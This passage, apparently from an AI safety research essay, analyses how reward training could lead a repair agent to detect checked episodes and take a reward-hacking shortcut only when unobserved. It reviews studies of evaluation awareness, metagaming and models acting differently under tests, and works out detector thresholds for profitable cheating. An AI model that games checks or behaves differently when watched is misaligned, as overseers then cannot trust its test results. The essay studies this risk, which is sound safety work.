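The point u = v = 0 is a saddle point in u and v: both slopes are zero, even though raising u and v together would raise reward. The general tendency θ still has a slope of −0.25 there, so the agent continues to drift towards compliance. Wheaton's argument that gradient descent favours neither of two properties that help only in combination holds exactly at this point. It fails if either u or v differs even slightly from zero, because the other then has a nonzero slope.

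Real networks start with small random weights, so they begin near the saddle and not on it. Measure time so that a parameter with a slope of 1 moves by 1 per unit of time. If u and v both start at a small size ε, each grows in proportion to its current size, as εe^(Gt), and reaches 1 after about

ln(1/ε)/G.

At θ = 0, where G is 0.5, a starting size of 0.01 takes about 9 units of time and one of 0.0001 takes about 18, so starting a hundred times smaller only doubles the time.

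Learning uniform compliance first makes the wait much longer. At θ = −5 the agent takes the shortcut in fewer than one episode in a hundred, so it gets little information about when the shortcut is worth taking. G falls from 0.5 to 0.013, and the wait lengthens by the same factor, about 38.

If θ can also change, the detector and compliance compete from the start. Under these payoffs, u and v grow by a factor of about 7.4 each time θ falls by 1, and each fall slows all later growth. The wait then rises roughly as 1/√ε instead of ln(1/ε).

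| Starting size of u and v | θ fixed at 0 | θ fixed at −5 | θ starts at 0 and falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9 | 350 | 15 |
| 0.0001 | 18 | 690 | 110 |
| 0.000001 | 28 | 1,040 | 1,000 |

If v is already 1, u has a slope of 0.5 from the start and there is no saddle to escape. The whole delay comes from having to build both u and v, so it matters a great deal whether a language model has the test feature before reward training begins.

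Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, derived similar laws for real networks. They calculated how long a network takes to leave its first plateau when some of its layers start at size ε. With one small layer, the time does not scale with ε. With two, it grows as ln(1/ε), as in the uv model. With three or more, it grows as 1/ε^(r−2), where r is the number of small layers. In every case, the time is inversely proportional to the strength of the signal, meaning the correlation between the inputs and the target.

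Adding a third small factor therefore lengthens the wait far more than starting from a smaller value does. If w were a product of three parameters that all began at 0.01, the wait at θ = 0 would be about 200 units instead of 9. Rawal and DeWeese also note that training stops when the computing budget runs out, so the final model lacks any feature still on its plateau. Their networks learn from examples with correct answers, and the signal stays fixed during the wait. But the repair agent's signal weakens as the agent learns to comply, so its plateau can be longer than their formula gives.

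### Learning one unit at a time

The saddle in the uv model is one case of a general pattern. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, proved that if a small network is at a point where its gradient is zero, a larger network has points that compute the same function and also have zero gradient. Adding a unit whose incoming and outgoing weights are zero gives one such point. If the small network is at its best solution but the larger one could do better, the matching point is a saddle under mild conditions.

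A network too small to hold a test detector can be trained until it finds the best uniform strategy and stops improving. If their result carries over from learning with correct answers to learning from reward, adding an unused unit that could become a detector turns that stopping point into a saddle point, so further training can move the network away from the uniform strategy.

Zhang and colleagues describe training as a series of such departures. The network slows near one saddle, starts using another unit, improves quickly, and slows again near the next. They found this pattern in fully connected, convolutional and simple attention networks. It depends on how training starts, and larger initial weights can make the same network improve smoothly. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) notes that nobody has yet established that the pattern holds throughout training, especially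 in deeper networks.

In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained a small reinforcement learning agent, a simulated mouse, to find cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. In one run, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and could be anywhere in the other 60%. The mouse could therefore do fairly well by always heading for the corner, and better by responding to where the cheese was.

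The network learned in three phases separated by sharp improvements. Starting positions with the cheese above or to the left of the mouse dominated its internal structure in the first two phases, and other directions became important only during the transition to the third. Late in training, its internal structure kept changing while its behaviour hardly changed. A detector could likewise be changing inside a model whose measured behaviour looks stable.

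### Cues that help only in combination

A plateau's length also depends on the pattern the detector has to pick up. Suppose an episode is checked when exactly one of two flags is set. Each flag is then equally common in checked and unchecked episodes, so a detector that reads only one flag can't tell them apart.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measured this kind of difficulty by the leap, the largest number of new inputs that a network must pick up at once to make further progress. With d inputs, each randomly +1 or −1, learning a target with a leap of k takes on the order of d^(k−1) steps, or d steps if k is 1. The product of four inputs has a leap of 4, because knowing any three of them doesn't help predict the product. Learning it with 100 inputs takes something like a million steps.

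Adding simpler terms to the target removes most of the difficulty. The sum

z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄

depends on the same four inputs but has a leap of only 1, since each term brings in one new input. The network can learn it in roughly 100 steps. In an experiment with 100 inputs, Abbe and colleagues used a target whose terms brought in one, then four, then four, then five new inputs. The network learned the terms one after another, with plateaus in between.

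A test detector is easiest to learn when a single crude cue already helps and every further cue improves on it. Rewarding simpler functions helped Avida organisms evolve a complex one in much the same way. Abbe and colleagues proved the formula for a restricted class of targets and two-layer networks, but its general form is a conjecture. The formula also assumes a network that starts from random weights. A pretrained model may already combine the flags for some other purpose, which would shorten the leap.

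*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) finds a comparable effect in a theoretical model of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program can check the answers. When training mixes problems that need different numbers of reasoning steps, progress on easier problems carries over to harder ones if the gaps in difficulty are small. If the gaps are large, performance improves suddenly after long delays.

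### Interference between episodes

Reinforcement learning can also plateau because the agent's own behaviour generates its training data. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) analyses a task with two situations and two actions, in which each situation rewards a different action. The policy has a separate parameter for each situation and one shared parameter that favours the same action in both.

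The model Schaul and colleagues studied nearly describes the repair agent. Let J₁ be how often the agent takes the shortcut in unchecked episodes and J₂ how often it complies in checked ones. The conditional strategy is then (1, 1), uniform compliance is (0, 1) and the uniform shortcut is (1, 0). Schaul and colleagues proved that (1, 1) is the stable optimum and that the other two points are saddles. In their model, neither uniform strategy is a local optimum, but the gradient is close to zero around both.

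The shared parameter steers the agent towards that flat region. Learning in one situation pushes the parameter in a direction that harms performance in the other, so the agent can improve in the situation with the stronger signal while getting worse in the other. Of the runs that started with low performance, about 20% passed through a very flat plateau. The speed of learning at the slowest point is 2J₁²(1 − J₁)². If the agent takes the shortcut in 1% of unchecked episodes at that point, it learns about 640 times more slowly than if it does so in half of them.

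The plateaus disappeared when each situation had its own parameters, when the agent chose its actions at random during training, or when it learned from correct answers. Correct answers help because they make the learning signal strongest where the agent does worst. In reinforcement learning, an agent that never takes the right action gets no learning signal.

Work on language models later found related interference. *POPE* (2026) trained a model on a hard problem together with an easy one. Progress on the hard problem stalled when the easy one was unrelated, and sped up slightly when the two were closely related. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that problems a model can already solve account for most of the learning signal in RLVR, and that learning them can make the model worse at others.

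*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) includes a toy example that is closer to a half-built detector. Easy and hard prompts need opposite answers, but the policy's only input is a single number whose values overlap between the two kinds. The policy starts with a strong bias towards the answer for easy prompts. When two prompts look alike but need different answers, their gradients conflict. Gradients from checked and unchecked episodes should conflict in the same way when the agent can barely tell the episodes apart.

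None of this work trained a model on checked and unchecked episodes, but it suggests that a conditional strategy may take a long time to appear when uniform compliance is much easier to learn. It also suggests that slow progress doesn't imply a drop in reward along the way.

### Where a real valley can appear

The earlier reward model produced a valley when the agent lost points by running the detector. Something similar happens here if training penalises large values of u and v. Suppose training subtracts 0.01(u² + v²) from the reward, and the agent has already learned to comply, with θ fixed at −5. The penalty for a given w is smallest when u and v are equal, and it is then 0.02w.

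| w | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.007 |
| 1 | −0.015 |
| 2 | −0.018 |
| 3 | −0.001 |
| 5 | +0.150 |
| 8 | +0.316 |

This is a true fitness valley. Near w = 0, reward pushes u and v away from zero at a rate of 0.013 per unit of size, while the penalty pulls them back at 0.02, so small values shrink to zero. At θ = 0, reward would push at 0.5, and u and v would grow despite the same penalty.

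The trap depends on penalising the detector alone. Many training procedures use weight decay, which pulls all parameters towards zero. If the same penalty also applied to θ, it would hold θ at about −2.8, where reward pulls on u and v with a strength of 0.11, and the valley would disappear. However, a penalty on extra reasoning could apply to the detector alone if the agent needed that reasoning only to look for tests.

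Tasks with several steps can have valleys even without a penalty. Suppose the agent must first open the test file, which lowers its score by 0.2, and then rewrite it, which adds 1. If it takes each step with probability t, its expected gain is t² − 0.2t. That is negative until t reaches 0.2, because the agent often opens the file without rewriting it. An agent that never opens the file can avoid this valley by first becoming more likely to rewrite the file if it did open it, but that route is flat because the agent's score doesn't change along it.

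Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst (2024) give a fuller example in *Behind the Myth of Exploration in Policy Gradients*. A car starts on the floor of the higher of two valleys and earns more reward the lower it is, so it should cross the hill into the other valley. Its policy has only two parameters, yet the average reward has a local peak as well as a global one, so gradient ascent can settle on the worse policy.

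Adding a bonus for visiting varied positions removed the local peak. A moderate bonus left a single peak close to the best policy, but a large one moved the peak too far from that policy. Bolland and colleagues show that this trade-off is general: a bonus that preserves the best policy in every task cannot be relied on to remove false peaks. Developers often add bonuses for varied behaviour, so their training may unintentionally remove some barriers to a conditional strategy.

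### Getting past a barrier

Larger steps can carry a model off a narrow peak. Near a peak with curvature λ, a step of size η multiplies the model's distance from the top by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the top and lands further away than the last, so the model leaves the peak. Peaks with lower curvature can still hold it, so larger steps don't help with broad peaks. Developers have limited room to use this in language models. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) describes a typical learning rate of one millionth and reports that raising it tenfold made training less stable and cut accuracy on a mathematics contest by roughly 30%.

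Noise in the gradient can push a model down into a valley and out on the other side. For a valley of depth D in one dimension, steady noise of standard deviation s multiplies the typical wait by about

e^(2D/(ηs²)).

The valley in the table is 0.011 deep, so the factor is only about 10 if ηs² is 0.01 but about 8 billion if ηs² is 0.001. Noise can carry a model across a shallow valley, but the chance of crossing falls steeply as the valley deepens, as with the Metropolis algorithm. It also falls steeply as the steps shrink. An agent that almost never takes the shortcut also produces little noise in the directions that affect shortcut-taking.

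Saddles are easier to leave. Rawal and DeWeese summarise earlier results on ordinary saddles, where some direction curves upward. Plain gradient descent from a random start almost never ends on one, though it can take exponentially long to pass a series of them. Adding suitable noise makes the escape efficient. These guarantees don't cover the flatter saddles that arise with three or more small layers, because those may have no upward curvature to escape along.

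Extra dimensions help because a point is a trap only if every direction leads down. In Zhang and colleagues' result, for example, one additional unit can turn a stopping point into a saddle. But billions of parameters don't guarantee a way out. In the penalised uv model, every additional detector unit would have the same penalty and weak signal.

Changing the data can also help gradient descent reach conditional behaviour. In Esser and Kraut's model of a changing environment, an intermediate form could multiply during a favourable phase, and something similar is possible for a single model. Suppose the repair agent has settled at θ = −5 without any penalty on u and v, and inspectors then check only one episode in ten. Taking the shortcut is now rewarded on average, so θ climbs back to 0 in about 260 units of time. Meanwhile, u and v grow enough to bring a detector of size 0.0001 to working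 strength, which would have taken 690 units at θ = −5. When the inspectors go back to checking half of the episodes, the agent already has a working detector. If they go back too soon, u and v will have barely grown.

### Searching with a cloud of models

Evolution strategies are intermediate between gradient descent and an evolving population. They make many randomly altered copies of a model, score each copy, and move the model towards the changes that scored well. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) showed that this process maximises the average reward of all the copies. If the copies vary widely enough, some land beyond a gap, and their scores reflect the reward on the far side.

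They tested this on simple two-dimensional landscapes. In one, a strip with zero reward and no slope interrupted a steady climb. A wide cloud crossed it, while a narrow cloud and ordinary gradient following did not. Gradient following with momentum, which carries over part of the previous steps, also crossed it. But on a second landscape with nothing beyond an edge, momentum carried the search into the empty region, while the wide cloud stayed where it was.

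On a path that narrowed as it rose, the wide cloud stopped early because too many copies fell off the sides, while ordinary gradient following went all the way up. A wide search therefore favours strategies that still work after random changes to the parameters. A conditional strategy that needed a finely tuned detector would be hard to maintain with such a search.

Until recently this had little practical relevance for language models. In 2025, *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues) reported the first successful use of evolution strategies to fine-tune every parameter of models with billions of parameters. Some developers may now train models with a method that can in principle cross gaps. Whether it does depends on how wide the cloud is compared with the gap.

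### A landscape that traps the search

One toy model, known as "tessellating hills", shows local search getting stuck in a landscape that at first offers steady progress. It turns the fable about a ball rolling past growing bumps, told in the first section, into a mathematical function. The search tries to minimise

L(x) = −x₀ + ε Σ xⱼ · splotchⱼ(x),

where the sum runs over 16 coordinates besides x₀. The first term rewards a steady increase in x₀. Each "splotch" is a repeating pattern of hills made from a few random waves, and its hills grow as its own coordinate xⱼ moves away from zero.

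With ε set at 0.0025, the hills start out small. If a pattern has a slope of 4, its coordinate must reach about 100 before its hills can cancel the pull on x₀. But some patterns deflect the search in a direction that increases their own coordinate, which strengthens them and increases the deflection. In the published run, x₀ rose steadily for about 2,500 steps while the other coordinates wandered. A self-reinforcing combination of patterns then came to dominate, and after about 4,000 steps the search was stuck in a local minimum, despite some added noise.

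The model's creator saw this as selection among patterns, in which those best at reinforcing themselves win. A reader reproduced the effect with a single pattern, which had no competitors, and objected that selection may not be the cause. The search may just get stuck on the first ridge that isn't perpendicular to its path. The creator replied that some random landscapes showed no trapping. The reader found that in one of these the ridges happened to be exactly perpendicular to x₀, which should become rarer with more dimensions.

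Both agreed that the search gets stuck, and the objection is about why. The more important limitation is that the feedback is built into the function, which the creator called contrived. The search also takes steps of fixed length, so once the hills dominate the gradient, only a small part of each step goes towards x₀. The model shows that a smooth start doesn't rule out a later trap, but it gives no reason to expect growing hills between uniform compliance and a test-conditional strategy.

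### The nearly straight path of language models

The best evidence about the route language models take comes from their weights, recorded during training. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The change in each layer is a large table of numbers. They kept only its strongest rank-one part, in which every row is a multiple of the same row, and scaled that part up to the size of the full change. A 4,000 × 4,000 table has 16 million entries, but its rank-one part can be described by about 8,000 numbers.

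Adding only these parts to the original models recovered 99% of the trained models' reasoning performance on average, though early in training the rank-one part did slightly worse than the full update. The main direction changed almost linearly during training, with an average R² of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect straight-line fit. Neither property appeared when the models learned from example answers instead of rewards.

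Wang and colleagues fitted a straight line to the path of each weight in 13 training set-ups, with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. In their main run, more than 70% of the weights had an R² above 0.7. When the same model learned from example answers, R² values centred on about 0.4. The paths stayed straight with a larger learning rate and with a different optimiser. Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to noisy rewards, which obscure rare patterns, so only frequent ones move the weights consistently in one direction. When they added noise to training on example answers, the median R² rose from 0.43 to nearly 0.6.

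These paths are predictable enough that extrapolating them can save computing. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) does this by fitting a line to the rank-one part of early training. Wang and colleagues extended a line through the weights at steps 0 and 300, and performance improved up to about step 900 before it declined. The straight path had no valley that stopped the model, at least over that distance.

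Wang and colleagues' mathematical explanation fits the view that reward training only strengthens what a model already has, as in the two-parameter policy where w has a slope from the start. But they assume that the model stays close to its starting point, so that the average gradient of its initial successes determines the direction of training. Under that assumption, training can strengthen an existing test feature but cannot build one from u = v = 0.

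But straight, low-rank paths don't rule out saddles, because escaping a saddle also tends to produce low-rank changes. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proved that the best direction out of the first saddle is biased towards low rank in a network's deeper layers. An R² of 0.7 is also a loose standard for a straight-line fit, since a weight that grows exponentially from 0.01 to 1, as u does in the uv model, has an R² of 0.76.

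The training tasks were also mostly mathematics and code with consistent rewards. No part of the reward depended on recognising a test. If noisy rewards do filter out rare patterns, a cue that appears in few episodes might barely influence the path. A small component that hardly affects benchmark scores could still matter for behaviour under test.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) starts from the related idea that if a model behaves roughly like a mixture of several policies, training may change how often it expresses each one without changing the policies themselves. The average reward of such a mixture is the weighted average of its members' rewards. For a repair agent that mixes uniform compliance (reward 0), the uniform shortcut (−1) and the perfect conditional strategy (+0.5), shifting weight to the conditional strategy always raises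 reward. Training therefore doesn't have to pass through the half-built versions, provided the finished strategy is already in the mixture.

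## Do language models already have the detector?

The saddle in the previous section arises when training has to build both a feature that detects tests and a behavioural response to it. A language model may already have the feature. Its pretraining text includes exam questions, benchmark papers and accounts of how developers train and test AI, so it could learn what a test looks like before it receives any reward.

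Researchers call the ability to tell a test from real use "evaluation awareness". A model may have this ability but use it only when asked. It may also remark that it is being tested and still behave as it would outside a test. Studies often report the ability and its uses under one name, but they matter differently for the fitness valley, because the ability is the detector and acting on it is the behavioural divergence.

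### Asking models to sort transcripts

In 2025, Needham, Edkins and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well language models distinguish tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study had nine frontier models classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources as one or the other. The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a more test-like score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The highest AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

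Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer material. Their 413 test transcripts came from 29 benchmarks, including ones for software repair, hacking challenges and scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. The 333 transcripts of real use came mainly from publicly shared coding sessions, shared chat links and public chat collections. Each model read a transcript and answered up to five questions, such as whether a user or an evaluator would receive the output. Its score for the transcript was the share of answers that pointed to a test. Li and colleagues chose the questions separately for each model, because a set that worked well for one could work poorly for another.

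The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. If the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal spread, the two classes' average scores are 1.0 standard deviations apart at the low end of this range and 1.7 at the high end. With a threshold halfway between the averages, the weakest detector is right 69% of the time and the strongest 81%. The repair agent's break-even accuracy was 75%, so some of the twelve models fall below it and others above. With the best threshold, the agent would gain about 0.055 from the weakest detector and about 0.20 from the strongest.

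Li and colleagues regard this kind of measurement as an upper limit, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unasked. This reasoning assumes the model answers honestly. Asking the question may also make every transcript look more like a test. The AUROC is unaffected if that shift is the same for tests and real use, but the shift may differ between them.

Coding sessions produced many false alarms. When six models judged real sessions, the average score ran from 0.41 to 0.60, depending on which model family had written the agent's side. All six judges found the sessions by Claude Opus 4.5 the most natural. In further experiments, most of this came from the agent's writing style and little from the user's request. Three of the newest models gave average scores above 0.83 on a selection of benchmarks. If the hit rate is 0.83 and the false-alarm rate is 0.5,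 "no test" is about 2.9 times as common in real use as in tests. The repair agent needs a ratio above K, which was 3. This comparison is rough, because the two averages come from different questions and partly different models, but it puts a coding agent close to the threshold.

### Nearly perfect on ordinary tests, useless on realistic ones

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found much better separation between tests and real use. They had access to OpenAI's own traffic, and collected GPT-5.2's transcripts from six groups of tests and from 300,000 real ChatGPT conversations. They gave each transcript to a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether it came from a test. The copies flagged as tests between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts in every test group, and 5.38% of the real conversations.

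Even for the group with the lowest hit rate, "no test" is about 85 times as common in real conversations as in tests. A repair agent with that detector would score 0.46, and a perfect detector would raise that only to 0.50. The difference between this result and the one for coding sessions is probably partly due to the material. Williams and colleagues left out coding traffic and conversations with attached files, while the real transcripts in *EvalDetectBench* include many coding sessions and some deliberately provocative prompts, which are easier to mistake for tests.

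The copies' reasoning suggested that they relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many false alarms came from students with homework and from users trying out the model. This counts against the model having a deep understanding of its situation, but selection doesn't require one, since a fixed set of input numbers was enough for Ofria's digital organisms to detect a test.

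The detector failed when tests had the same format as real use, as a detector that depends on format should. Williams and colleagues cut real conversations off after a user's message and had GPT-5.2 write the next reply. Copies of the model flagged only 5.12% of these simulated conversations, a slightly smaller share than of the real ones. A repair agent that relied on such a detector would score about −0.95, hardly better than the −1 for taking the shortcut everywhere. If about a third of all inspections had the same format as real use, the ratio would fall below 3 even if the agent recognised nearly all the others.

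Tests this realistic are harder to make when an agent uses tools, because something has to supply the tools' replies. Williams and colleagues had one language model simulate the replies and another pick the real session from a pair. With a bare simulator, the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, and records of earlier tool replies, the figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that newer models are better at detecting inconsistencies in simulated replies, so an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

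### Noticing without being asked

Because nobody asks the repair agent whether it is in a test, Williams and colleagues also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for unprompted remarks. One monitor flagged statements that the model was in an alignment test. Another flagged metagaming (reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the work). In the table, each signal counts as a test detector, and the agent is assumed to take the shortcut whenever the signal is absent.

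| Signal | Tests | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | (1 − f)/(1 − h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer when asked | Private question-answering test | 98.9% | 5.4% | 85 |
| Answer when asked | Simulated conversations | 5.1% | 5.4% | 1.0 |
| Metagaming | Reward-hacking tests | 76.0% | 0.12% | 4.2 |
| Metagaming | Scheming tests | 61.9% | 0.12% | 2.6 |
| Statement that it is in a test | Scheming tests | 26.8% | 0.018% | 1.4 |
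| Statement that it is in a test | Reward-hacking tests | 1.2% | 0.018% | 1.0 |

Reward-hacking tests include coding tasks that nobody can solve honestly, and scheming tests look for models that secretly work against their instructions. GPT-5.2 almost never said it was in a test during real use, but it also said so in only a minority of the alignment-test transcripts. A complying agent that took the absence of such a statement as permission to take the shortcut would lose reward at K = 3. Metagaming was much more common in those tests. Its absence would be a good enough signal in the reward-hacking tests, where the ratio is 4.2, but not in the scheming tests, where it is 2.6. For an agent that begins by taking the shortcut everywhere, every row of the table is good enough, because h/f then only has to exceed one third.

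More recent models mention tests more often. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI, who compared six models both in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar situations from real coding work. The models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

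Counts of how often models mention being tested set a lower limit on how often they recognise tests. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that don't write out their reasoning mentioned tests less than 1% of the time, but did not obviously behave as if they were unaware of them. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe.

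### Signals inside the model

Researchers can also look for the distinction in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights chosen to separate one kind of input from another. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used such probes on Llama-3.3-70B and compared them with simple classifiers given only a prompt's length or its special tokens.

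Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes for six open models from 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one framed it as coming from a real user and the other from an evaluator. They tested the probes on real chats and on questions from MASK, an honesty benchmark. At each model's best layer, the probe reached an AUROC above 0.7, while random directions stayed near 0.5.

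The models rarely mention being tested. On 1,000 MASK questions, at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign of awareness. The probe also didn't predict which questions would draw such a remark. Its correlation with the remarks never exceeded 0.19, about what a random direction gave. But when Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations towards the "test" side, three of the four models they tried mentioned tests more often. Qwen3-8B's average score for these mentions rose by up to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The internal signal can therefore influence what a model writes, even though it normally has little visible effect.

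These signals may not generalize. MASK questions differ from ordinary chats in topic, style and length, and a probe may pick up some of those differences. Heidari and colleagues think the differences are unlikely to be the main thing their probes detect, because their 16 pairs matched in those respects, but they cite Devbunova (2026), who warns that changes in prompt format can mislead probes. The probes also did worse than chance at several layers.

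*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports weaker results still. It tested how well ten probes predicted a marker in the model's output on four benchmarks. The best probe had a median score of 0.661, on the same scale as the AUROC. Four probes built from contrasting prompts had medians between 0.45 and 0.56. One of these reached 0.931 on a single benchmark but fell below chance on real chats, so a probe that scores well on one test may be detecting something peculiar to that test.

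### When the ability appears

The Olmo3 models are useful here because their developers released checkpoints from successive stages of training. Heidari and colleagues found that the base models, which had only been pretrained, already separated tests from real chats. Separation improved with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then stayed about the same through preference and reasoning training. The probe's direction also hardly changed after supervised fine-tuning.

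The models' outputs changed more. In the larger Olmo3 model, the share of outputs with some sign of awareness was 0.9% after pretraining, 3.4% after fine-tuning and 6.1% after training for reasoning. The later stages seem to have made the model more likely to mention a distinction it could already draw.

If pretraining generally produces a usable feature for detecting tests, reward training doesn't start at the saddle. But a probe shows only that a distinction is present, and training might still be slow to use a weak or unreliable feature.

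The signal also grows with scale. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that probe performance rose with model size in four families, roughly as a power law. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) found that the layers carrying the signal shift with size in Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, but not in Llama 3.2, where only two sizes were available. In *EvalDetectBench*, the newest model did best in each of the three closed families, though newer models may differ in training as well as size.

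Reinforcement learning appears to increase how much models reason about tests. In OpenAI's study, reasoning about grading and oversight became more common during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose stated evaluation awareness rose from 20% to 80% during training. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's more recent finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. These increases could reflect a better detector, a greater readiness to mention tests, or both.

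### Acting on the distinction

Recognising a test can change a model's behaviour in either direction. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* describes a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which covert misbehaviour increased when researchers deleted awareness of a test from models' reasoning and decreased when they added it.

Hsu and Arnesen found the opposite pattern. All six of their models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Much seemed to depend on what a model thought the test was measuring. Models succeeded in 61.3% of the runs where they correctly identified the aim. They succeeded in only 22.8% of the runs where they thought the test measured resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material, presumably because they treated the warning as one of those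 instructions. Infobae notes that the test cases were only approximately matched to real ones.

Anthropic looks inside its models for evidence that awareness of being tested affects what they do. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the company's results for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge concluded from internal readings that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. The figure covers only audits, so it doesn't provide a false-alarm rate.

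In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) removed the need for models to detect a test by telling them they were in one. The task tempted models to take a shortcut, and some prompts opened with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's shortcut rate from 34% to 7%. The older Claude Fable 5.1 was given the same information, but its rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the line might have had some effect simply by drawing attention to behaviour.

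### Recognising a test and recognising a check

Most of these studies compare tests with real use, but in reward training the repair agent gains only by distinguishing checked episodes from unchecked ones, and both may look like tests. GPT-5.2 flagged as tests every transcript from SWE-Bench, a public set of software repair tasks, and 99.5% of those from a private coding benchmark. If training episodes resemble these, the detector will flag nearly all of them, checked or not. Its hit rate and false-alarm rate will then be almost equal, making it useless for this purpose even if it separates tests from chats well.

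Metagaming comes closer to what the agent needs, because it concerns how someone will judge the work, and its frequency varies between tests. Williams and colleagues found it in 76% of reward-hacking transcripts, 29% of SWE-Bench transcripts and 17% of transcripts from the private coding benchmark. If we treat the reward-hacking tests as checked episodes and a coding benchmark as unchecked ones, transcripts without metagaming are just under 3.0 times as common in unchecked episodes with SWE-Bench, and about 3.5 times as common with the private benchmark. The detector would then be roughly at the repair agent's threshold, though real training episodes could easily be harder to tell apart than these.

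peralice's results suggest that the newest models may draw a distinction of this kind. Claude Fable 5.2 took almost no shortcuts in most of the environments that peralice's group had built to tempt models. On an ordinary benchmark task that happened to have exploitable flaws, it did take them. That was a single task, and peralice had raised its target score to make an honest solution harder, so the pressure to cheat may have differed as well as the model's expectation of a check.

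## How fast does reinforcement learning amplify a rare conditional strategy?

An agent may be able to recognise a check but almost never act on that recognition. Suppose the repair agent complies in nearly every training episode but happens to follow the complete test-conditional strategy in a small fraction, π₀. As with the mixture of finished policies described earlier, there is then no fitness valley to cross. But reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the agent already shows occasionally. If the strategy is rare enough, the wait for it to appear can block training as effectively as a valley would.

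### Two laws of growth

Let A be the strategy's advantage, meaning how much more it earns on average than the behaviour it competes with. Under the repair agent's original payoffs, a perfect conditional strategy scores 0.5 and uniform compliance scores 0, so A is 0.5. If π is the strategy's current probability, the average reward is Aπ, and the slope of that reward with respect to the strategy's log-odds is

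Aπ(1 − π).

Plain policy gradient raises the log-odds at this rate. While the strategy is rare, the rate is close to Aπ, so it is a thousand times smaller for a strategy a thousand times rarer. Geodesic, an AI safety research group, explains in a blog post on toy models of reinforcement learning that the update to an action depends on both how much better than average the action is and how often the agent samples it.

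Each unit of log-odds therefore takes a time of 1/(Aπ(1 − π)). Adding this up from π₀ to a probability of one half gives a total of about

1/(Aπ₀),

plus a much smaller term that grows with ln(1/π₀).

An evolving population doesn't put rare types at this disadvantage. Each individual reproduces at a rate that depends on its own fitness, however few others share its type. The log-odds of the fitter type then rise at the constant rate A, a pattern that biologists call replicator dynamics, and the time to reach one half is about

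ln(1/π₀)/A.

In simple cases the same law holds for natural gradient methods, which measure the size of a training step by how much it changes the agent's behaviour.

| Starting probability | Plain policy gradient | Replicator-like updates |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2,000 | 14 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2,000,000 | 28 |

The units of time depend on the learning rate, so the times are mainly useful for comparison within a column. Making the strategy a thousand times rarer multiplies the first wait by a thousand but only doubles the second.

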